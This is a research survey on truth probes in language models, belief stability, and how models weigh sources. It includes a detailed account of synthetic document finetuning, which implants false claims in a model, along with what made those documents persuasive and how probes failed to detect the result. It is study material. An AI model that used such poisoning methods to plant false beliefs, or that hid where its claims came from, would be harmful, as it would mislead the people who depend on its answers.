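A persona prompt gives the model at least some reason to treat a claim differently. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) found that text with no bearing on a claim can also shift a probe's output. They tested Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on pairs of related sentences. For example, the premise that December falls in New York's winter supports the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December.

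Let $p(h)$ be the probability a probe gives to the hypothesis alone, $p(h; q^+)$ the probability after a relevant premise, and $p(h; q')$ the probability after an irrelevant one. The researchers measured

$$E = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q^+) - p(h)|}$$

The effect of irrelevant text on a probe's output, relative to the effect of a relevant premise, should be 0, because irrelevant text is not evidence about the hypothesis. For a logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses alone in Llama-2-7B, it averaged 0.85 with unrelated premises and 0.89 when the researchers replaced the premise's letters with random characters. Random characters therefore shifted the probe's output nearly as much as real evidence did, even though the probe was 92% accurate when a relevant premise was present. Training the probe with premises included reduced the averages to 0.56 for unrelated premises and 0.43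 for random characters.

The same probe also responded in part to what the premise asserted. The probe's score for a hypothesis that follows from the premise rose from 0.50 when the hypothesis appeared alone to 0.75 when the text called the premise correct, and to 0.61 when the text called it incorrect. The rise to 0.61 is defensible if the model has learned that the premise is true, whatever the text claims. Schouten and colleagues accept judging a hypothesis either by the text or by what the model has learned, and the probe's scores seem to fall somewhere between the two.

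Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the truth direction, by pushing the activations of an affirmed premise toward "false" along it. In Llama-2-13B this lowered the probability of hypotheses that follow from the premise by up to about ten points and raised the probability of those that contradict it, so the direction affects the model's inferences. But the probes did poorly enough on coherence that Schouten and colleagues think it misleading to call what these probes measure a belief. The problem could be in the models or in the probes. Several probing methods had similar problems, which makes a flaw in one method less likely, but the models are also small by current standards.

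### Stability as a further condition

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how relabeling some statements as true changes a probe's classification of others. They used 21 open models and relabeled statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, like those in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study. The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled one kind of neither-true-nor-false statement as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true.

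The probe lost few true statements: under 2% for cities, under 4% for medicines and under 8% for word definitions. The model doesn't change in this experiment, so the result describes how its activations are arranged. True statements seem to lie far enough from the rest that a probe can include thousands of invented ones without losing many true ones. Invented names often caused as many losses as fictional ones, or more, but the numbers are too small to rank the two reliably.

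Prompting gave very different results. The researchers showed models 100 statements of one kind, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. After statements about invented cities, the median model stopped accepting 51 to 53% of the truths about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 27% after fictional cities. For word definitions, the figures were 49 to 67% and 34%. The models may have changed their answers without changing what they believe, because after a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, "neither true nor false" is a reasonable guess at the answer the questioner wants. Their activations might have stayed much the same, but this design can't test that, because the researchers never ran the probes on statements preceded by that text.

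Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn stability into a proposed property of each single belief. Their starting point is an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb: a belief should remain probable when we condition it on anything else the agent does not reject. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of statements that a model does not disbelieve and $t$ is its threshold for belief, the stability of a belief $P$ is the share of other statements that leave it above the threshold:

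$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{\left|\mathcal{X} \setminus \{P\}\right|}$$

One method estimates $\Pr(P \mid x)$ by running a probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". A model may assign the same probability to "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France". If it still treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

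Across 12 models, a belief's probability accounted for somewhat less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, although that could reflect the wording of the statements or the shared method of probing. The method labels "Given x, P" as neither true nor false whenever x is false. If the probabilities are coherent, an unrelated x with a 40% chance of being false therefore caps the probability of "Given x, P" at 60%, so a belief can look fragile without conflicting with x.

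The researchers matched beliefs by their individual probability and then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more, on average, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The stability measure therefore helps predict which answers a model will keep, whether or not they are correct, since a misconception repeated throughout the corpus could be just as stable as a well-known fact.

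## What happens to belief signals when false documents are added to training

A misconception repeated throughout the training text might look the same inside a model as knowledge does. Researchers can test this by training a model further on documents that assert something false, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and then measuring its answers and activations again. The added documents change the training text but not the facts, so if a supposed truth signal now marks the false claim as true, it was following the text.

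A language model has no other way to learn about ovens, though. A person who read thousands of articles about 450°F cakes might reasonably change her mind too, so the change alone doesn't show that a model weighs evidence badly. Bayes' rule says how documents $D$ should affect the odds of a claim $C$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(\neg C \mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \neg C)}$$

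The first factor on the right is the odds that the claim is true before reading the documents. The second compares how likely the documents would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. A careful reader therefore resists claims that conflict with much of what she already knows. She also shouldn't change her odds if she learns that somebody fabricated the documents, since fabricated documents are about equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

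### How synthetic document finetuning works

*Believe It or Not* applies this design to 24 false claims, using a method called synthetic document finetuning:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, over several paragraphs, with background and consequences. In reality, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections in August 2022. In the invented version it passes by 52% to 48%, thanks to high rural turnout, and triggers a six-week ban.
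2. A language model lists types of document that could mention this, such as news articles and textbooks, and comes up with specific ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document, exclude the tag from the loss, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finished model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
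4. They train an existing chat model on the mixture by ordinary next-token prediction.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with one claim at a time. Nine claims were egregiously false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. Five concerned recent events that the model's original training text covered, and five concerned events after that text ended.

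The researchers compared this method with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model associates a subject with a new object, such as "the best temperature for cakes" with 450°F.

### Using a claim and defending it

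A model might repeat a false claim without connecting it to anything else. To test for this, the researchers set tasks where the claim mattered but the question never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety in a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged which version of the facts each response matched. Prompted and finetuned models both used the false claims widely, though they used egregious ones less. Finetuning on the inverse cube law even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly, but the method is built for single associations, and the researchers had to break each story into one-sentence edits.

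The model applied the claim less often in indirect tasks when the researchers replaced the 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description. Its answers to direct questions stayed about the same.

The researchers next tested whether the models would keep asserting the claims when challenged. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claims. When told to say what it really believed, the prompted model answered that Kansas had defeated the amendment, while the finetuned model repeated the false 52% to 48% result. Finetuned models generally kept asserting all but the egregious claims.

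More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning, even when the instructions encouraged it to look for contradictions. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

Finetuned models largely abandoned the false claim under one kind of challenge, a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts. But a search result with the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false claim. Both models followed the search results, so the correction is poor evidence that the finetuned model had retained the true facts.

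### What the truth probes found

For the internal test, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of the 70B model, using 200 true and false statements about encyclopedia entries. They then applied the probe to two-choice questions about each implanted claim, and counted a success only when it labeled the false answer true and the true answer false. After finetuning, the probe reversed the labels this way at a high rate for most claims, but again not for the egregious ones.

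Prompting also produced a high rate of reversals, even though prompted models readily gave up the claims when challenged. A reversal on this probe therefore can't establish a lasting change of belief, because a system prompt can cause one without changing any weights. Telling the model to scrutinize its beliefs made reversals less common, and the drop was larger for prompting than for finetuning. Schouten and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to context.

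The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether any single direction could still separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained linear probes at layer 15 on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. They included implanted truths so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing synthetic training.

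These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the original training text ended and three of the five about recent events before then. The misses on later events are weak evidence about truth tracking, because the model had no other account of those events. The three misses on earlier events are more informative, because Llama's original training text contradicted those claims and the probes still could not distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

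It is harder to say what the probes detected in the other cases. The researchers broke one probe into components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can often interpret. Some features responded to false statements and others to hypothetical scenarios. Still others responded to things being normal or conventional. That may be an artifact, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and a probe could use that difference without detecting disbelief.

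### Plausible claims and labeled falsehoods

Finetuning worked better on false claims that the original model already rated as more probable, as Bayes' rule would suggest. The researchers measured this prior as the probability the model gave to the false option in two-choice questions before finetuning. It predicted how well finetuning would work, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. Most claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious ones.

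A model could also accept an egregious claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Tracking the truth could explain this resistance, but so would agreement with the training text, because the inverse square law appears in many textbooks and worked problems. The effect of plausibility therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

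The second factor in Bayes' rule gives a sharper test. The researchers added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were untrue. These warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked directly, the model easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed its answers. This is hard to explain if the model weighs evidence, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the belief signal follows what the text asserts.

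### What made the documents persuasive

The appendix of *Believe It or Not* also examines which features of a document affect belief. The researchers started with documents that contradicted the invented story in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story or more direct about its content raised belief substantially. Making them more realistic raised it much less.

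Apparent credibility had little effect on belief. The finished documents instilled the false claims about equally well whether they attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. But replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, especially when the model had to compare full accounts of the true and false versions. The cause is unclear because those accounts were technical and the rewriting also made many documents more generic.

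The experiment can't show that models ignore sources, because so many documents would convince even a reader who cared about credibility, whichever of the three versions they read. If that reader gave each document only a 51% chance of being right and treated all 40,000 as independent, the odds in favor of the claim would still rise by a factor of $(0.51/0.49)^{40{,}000}$, or about $10^{695}$. A better test would use few enough documents to leave the answer in doubt, and would give the named institutions a record of being right or wrong. Training can teach a model to absorb more from some tagged sources than others, but a famous name in a synthetic document may not be enough to have that effect.

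The experiment shows that the model failed to give the documents less weight for repeating a single source. They all came from one invented description, and the notices that called them synthetic should have made that clear.

### Mixing true and false text

Synthetic document finetuning normally supplies only the false version of a claim. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) instead varied the share of false text. Its dataset has 212 entities, each with a question, a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The researchers expanded these into 147,884 texts in styles ranging from encyclopedia articles to forum posts. To save computing time, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on only 52 of the entities. They call this continual pretraining, the further next-token training developers use to keep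 models up to date.

Their measure of belief was the difference in log-probability between the correct answer $y^+$ and the wrong one $y^-$:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

The paper also classifies the models' written answers. When 10% of the training texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% at 50% false text and to over 55% at 90% and above, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for 50% false text and above, which doesn't match the detailed results.

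Typically, 25 to 35% of answers matched neither option. The false answer made up about a tenth of the remaining answers at the lowest share of false text, somewhat over two fifths at 50%, and about four fifths or more above that. The models came fairly close to reproducing the mix of the new text, much as Krestnikov's small models split about evenly between correct answers and coherent errors. Individual preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then changed suddenly. When all the new text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

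Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations of earlier layers, to find where the change appeared. In a model with 36 layers, the preference for false answers was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. At the last layer, the correct answer's score trailed the wrong one's by an average of 7.3 when all the text was false, 4.5 when 90% was false and 1.5 when 50% was false. When only 10% was false, the correct answer still led by 3 to 4 in the late layers. The layer where the wrong answer took the lead varied by question. The wrong answer "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9, while "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until layer 26.

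Copying activations from the clean model into the late layers of the poisoned one restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. Late activations already contain most of the clean model's answer, so copying them partly amounts to copying the answer, and the result doesn't show that the new falsehood is stored in those layers. $\Delta LL$ measures which answer the model will give, so a separate truth signal could have survived the training without affecting any of these results.

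The training also sharply lowered scores on a commonsense benchmark, much more than similar training on correct text did. Early in training, models could give fluent but false reasons for their false answers, such as helium having four protons. Later they kept the answers, but their explanations degenerated into repetition. The models also gave more unclear answers to Russian questions than to English ones, whereas the claims in *Believe It or Not* carried over fully to Russian and three other languages. That study used a much larger model and more varied documents, and either could explain the difference.

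### A model that accepts any claim in a tag

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would treat any statement inside a special tag as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many claims, placing each document after a prompt that contained its claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

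A response counted as belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time in the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% at 100 training claims to about 60% at 4,000. In indirect reasoning tasks, the model often came close to one finetuned on the specific claim, but it abandoned the claim more easily when challenged.

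The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation would lead the model to output. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false claim in the tag and 0.007 after a true one. The new model averaged 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one. Models finetuned on a single claim averaged 0.006 for their own claim but 0.324 for other false claims, so their training had removed the sign of disbelief quite selectively.

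Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model averaged 1.46 falsity words with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models averaged almost none with the tag and about 0.3 without it. Adding the tag changed neither the weights nor the statements, so this readout depends partly on what the prompt presents as given and can't be a fixed estimate of whether a statement is true.

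Training on one false claim also made the models more likely to treat invented things in general as real. The original model gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.8% of being real. This average rose to 34.3% after finetuning on single claims and to 11.6% for the model with the tag. Both kinds of model still recognized real things as real. The synthetic documents may have taught the models that unfamiliar names usually refer to real things.

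### Belief or a role

Finetuning may only have taught Llama to role-play someone from a world where Kansas passed its amendment, since chat models can stay in character for a long time. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing. Testing harmful claims might help, because a model may refuse to role-play believing them, but the post concludes that this test isn't fully reliable either.

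*Believe It or Not* reports several results against the role-play reading. When the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did so on direct questions but often dropped the pretense when told to examine its reasoning. It also dropped the pretense in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, while finetuned models kept to the subtle claims and those about earlier events.

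In another experiment, researchers finetuned a model on conversations in which they told it, in the system prompt, that a claim was false and that it must pretend otherwise. Without that prompt, the model didn't believe the claim. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Ordinary finetuning on synthetic documents does change those answers, so the model probably isn't treating the documents as a cue to pretend. The same instruction prevented belief completely in conversations but was less effective in documents.

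These results don't rule out that the model is playing a role it never leaves. The models told to pretend had an instruction marking where the pretense began, so a question about their real beliefs had an obvious answer. A model trained on 40,000 documents has no such boundary and might keep playing a learned role under the same questioning. The features for hypothetical scenarios in the adversarial probe slightly support this reading, although the style of the documents could also explain them.

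Role-play is a more serious possibility for the model with the tag. In a 27-billion-parameter version, about 90% of responses followed the false claim, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt, so most were openly going along with it. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the 8B model for using a claim without mentioning its source. They point out that this could teach the model to hide the source without strengthening its belief in the claim.

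Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that usually recovered the assistant's normal answer even when the model was playing a flat-earther. Such a probe, trained on the original model, would help to show whether the finetuned model is only playing a role. If the probe still labeled the Kansas result false after finetuning, that would suggest the model is playing a role and its knowledge is unchanged. If it labeled the result true, the assistant's own default answer would have changed.

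## How models choose between named sources that disagree

To test whether a model takes the source of a claim into account, a researcher can show it two conflicting claims in a prompt, attribute each to a source, and then change only the sources. Since the claims and their wording stay the same, a change in the answer must come from the attribution. This is a cleaner test than training the model on thousands of false documents, which would persuade almost any reader regardless of who wrote them.

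Such a change has several possible explanations. The model may give more weight to a source because it is more often right. It may have learned to favor certain kinds of source without estimating how often they are right. If one source's claim also appears more often in the prompt, the model may be responding only to the repetition.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, and changed one attribute at a time to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible records. The models couldn't answer from memory because nothing in the records was real. The sources were also invented: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

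They measured source preference as the change in an answer's probability when the sources appear:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{claims with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{claims alone})$$

If a model gives record A a probability of 0.50 when no sources are named, and 0.65 when A comes from a government agency and record B from a stranger, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Each pair appeared in both orders because models tend to favor particular positions.

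Every model favored a record with a source over one marked "No source available". Across models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users behind them. All the models also leaned toward newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When the models had the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, most rarely used it, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking.

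None of these agencies had a track record, so the preference must depend on the type of source. It could be a sensible guess about accuracy, since a civil registry is probably more reliable about a birth date than a stranger is, or it could be deference to official-sounding names. This experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Famous names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used real brands in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with equivalent content under different names, and asked which was better. For news, they asked which story met higher journalistic standards, so a preference for one source doesn't mean that the model would believe its claims.

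The preferences were often strong and depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models seem to have learned something about what each source is good at.

Other results are harder to explain that way. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the prompt used its name, but only 53% when the prompt used its X handle. Some models favored outlets with more followers, and others favored outlets with fewer. Models also treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as signs of different levels of prestige, although the two phrases convey the same information. Khan and colleagues couldn't explain these deviations. An estimate of reliability shouldn't depend on how the prompt expresses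 an outlet's age, so the result for age suggests that models partly respond to associations with particular phrases.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling them not to favor any outlet did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

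The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora, and the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. Post-training seems to matter, because two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

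### Sources with a stated accuracy

Experimenters can separate a source's reliability from its reputation by leaving the source anonymous and stating how often it is right. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) did this in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, using multiple-choice questions in five languages. They first asked each question on its own, then added a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was always wrong.

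Their metric counts only questions that the model got right without the added sentence:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{right at first, then switched to X}}{\text{right at first, then gave any valid answer}}$$

This excludes cases where the model would have chosen X anyway. The rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
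| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma and Claude clearly respond to a source's stated accuracy. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the models aren't told that the researchers chose a wrong answer, and an answer from a source that is right 90% of the time is evidence.

Bayes' rule helps interpret the two flat rows. If a source's errors are spread equally over the wrong options, the odds favoring its answer should be 36 times higher when it is right 90% of the time than when it is right 20% of the time. A very confident model could still keep its own answer in every condition, so GPT-5.4 may not have ignored the stated accuracy. But confidence can't explain Qwen's results, because Qwen switched to the worst source's answer on more than a quarter of the questions and should have switched on many more for the best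 source.

The audit doesn't report how often an irrelevant sentence makes a model switch to X, so switch rates of a few percent may be ordinary instability. It also didn't test the models with extended reasoning.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how far the probability moved, which can reveal an influence too small to change the answer. For a four-option question and a source that is right with probability $r$, the log-odds of its answer should shift by

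$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The shift should be zero at a stated accuracy of 25%, where the source is only guessing, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 and 0.40 in the similarly small Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was never right. They moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor had ruled it out, so they could use negative evidence if it was explicit. Merely naming an answer seems to have had a strong effect, since attributing it to the user's dog still raised its log-odds by 2 or more on average.

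Larger models do better at choosing between sources that disagree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed a wrong answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source, so sycophancy toward the user can't explain all of their deference.

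### Swapping track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a source's reliability. In its scenarios, two sources disagree, and each has a record of reports that later checks confirmed or contradicted. The researchers swapped only these records and asked the model again which claim it supported. The claims and the number of times each appeared stayed the same, so neither reputation nor repetition can explain a change in the model's answer.

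When asked directly, six of the models identified the source with the better track record 99 to 100% of the time. But swapping the sources' track records changed their choices by 0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 6.3 for GPT-5.4, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 for Grok 4.3, 88.3 for Kimi-K2.6 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol. This is strong evidence that some models use track records and others largely don't, even when they can identify the better one. The measure doesn't show whether a model gives track records the right weight, because even a slight preference for the better source is enough to reverse every choice.

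The weak responses can be strengthened. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding a principle for weighing evidence to a structured record of that evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points.

### When a less credible source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues also gave models conflicting claims from government agencies and social media users, and varied how often the users' claim appeared. A second copy of the record from the same user moved the average preference toward that claim by 30.0 points, and a second copy from a different user moved it by 33.9. In both cases the models came to prefer the social media claim. When the prompt instead listed both users above a single copy, the preference moved by only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government's claim.

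The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly to the number of people behind it. Ravikiran and Vohra's results fit this. Telling models that most people chose a wrong option, which reports wide agreement without repeating any text, made them switch to it 12.5% of the time. Telling them that one subject expert chose it made them switch 41.1% of the time.

Telling models to ignore repetition and consider credibility weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer the same way whether or not a record was repeated, and asked it to consider credibility. In conflicts between government claims and claims with no source, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and retained 72.5% of the original preference for the government.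 A model's preference for institutional sources is therefore at least partly separable from its sensitivity to repetition.

When news outlets repeat a claim, they have often copied it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 articles. They then asked models to judge claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reports from different outlets instead of one report, acceptance of false claims rose from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The rise from 64% to 76% in Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

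Acceptance depended on more than the number of copies, however. Both Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, although the same 3-billion-parameter model had favored repeated records from a single user in tests by Schuster and colleagues. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues asked the model to choose between two answers, while this study asked whether a single claim was true. Attributing the copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News did not raise acceptance in any of the models.

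Telling the models that all three reports reprinted one wire story did not significantly change how often Llama or phi4 accepted the claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell to zero. That is an overcorrection, because three copies of one story should still count for as much as one report, and Gemini had accepted 64% of claims after a single report. Gemini also rejected the true claims that came with this note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

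Some newer models can correctly calculate how much repeated reports from one source are worth. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali gave models reports that each had a 65% chance of being right, and told them how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. At one intermediate level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702, so not all language models treat repetitions as independent evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still weighted three reports as 2.9 when they were complete duplicates and worth only one. But the prompts supplied every number the calculation needs, as in the earlier example of ninety copied documents, and real text almost never does.

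### What answers cannot reveal

A model that reverses every choice when the sources' track records are swapped may still have no separate internal estimate of their reliability. It could estimate how reliable each source is and use that estimate to weigh the source's claims. But it would make the same choices if it had learned only that text describing a source as usually right tends to go on to accept its answer. That pattern is enough because the prompt states the track record in words.

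A lack of response to source reliability is just as ambiguous, because a model may represent reliability without acting on it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source almost every time but didn't use that information in its choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their identification test as a measure of behavior, not of internal states. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model favored one kind of source when asked about credibility but the other when resolving conflicts.

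Shapira and colleagues took two open models and set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to a user's mistaken belief. The models then also revised their answers less often in response to experts and reference works, even when those sources were right. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the first set. Following a user and following an expert thus depend partly on the same weights, which suggests a shared mechanism for adopting claims from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether or where the models represent the difference in credibility between users and experts.

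## Whether source quality and strength of evidence are represented inside the model

A model's answers alone can't settle whether it estimates a source's reliability separately from what the source claims, so some researchers have searched the model's activations for a signal about the source itself. Such a signal might reflect an outlet's reputation or a professional writing style rather than how often the source is right. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary the quality of the evidence while keeping the name and style the same.

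### Impossible statistics in a group chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models with statistics that cannot be right. Each model read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst gave conflicting figures for a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate.

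The analyst's message comes in several versions. In the simplest, the analyst only says that retention is about 75%. In another, the analyst describes a method using 2,400 customer accounts and reports a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%. A third version has the same method but an interval of 74.97 to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 2400} \approx 0.0088$, so the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the third version's would require about eight million accounts.

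The other two domains have subtler flaws. The advertising experiment covers 14 regions, half of them without the ads. The message reports a p-value of 0.00003, but a test that compares the result with every possible split can't give one below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14. The disease message reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which are too noisy to correlate above roughly 0.75.

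The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

$$SPI = \frac{\hat y - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources' figures. If the analyst says 49% and the others say 80%, 82% and 85%, then $c$ is 82.3%. An estimate of 60% is two thirds of the way from $c$ to $a$, so the index is 0.67.

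When no other source agreed with the analyst, describing a suitable method raised the index considerably, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that second increase. Technical jargon that didn't suit the question had little more effect than a bare claim.

Most of the models can find some of these flaws when they see only the analyst's message. Acting as statistical reviewers, all six criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. For the retention claim, 95 to 100% of reviews named it. For the disease claim, five models named it in 75 to 97% of their reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. For the advertising claim, no model named it in more than 23% of its reviews.

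Results differ widely between the domains pooled in the 74% figure. The models mostly couldn't find the flaw in the advertising domain, so those results can't show that models fail to use what they know. In the retention domain, several models did discount the impossible interval. Averaged over all patterns of agreement, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 44% without statistics, 66% with valid statistics and 44% with impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave the impossible interval almost no credit, while the other three models gave it some.

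The disease domain provides the strongest evidence of a failure. Opus named the flaw in 96% of its reviews, yet in the chat the analyst's share of influence was higher with the impossible correlation (84%) than with the valid one (75%). Even this evidence is limited, because a reviewer asked to look for problems will list many, and Pradhan and Goley don't report how often the models also called the valid correlation too high.

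Models sometimes noticed the retention flaw in the chat and used the estimate anyway. They questioned the interval in their written reasoning in 12 to 29% of cases, and in 48 to 77% of those they still endorsed the analyst. Ignoring the interval and keeping the estimate can be reasonable, because an analyst who reports a wrong interval may still have counted the accounts correctly.

### What a checklist changed

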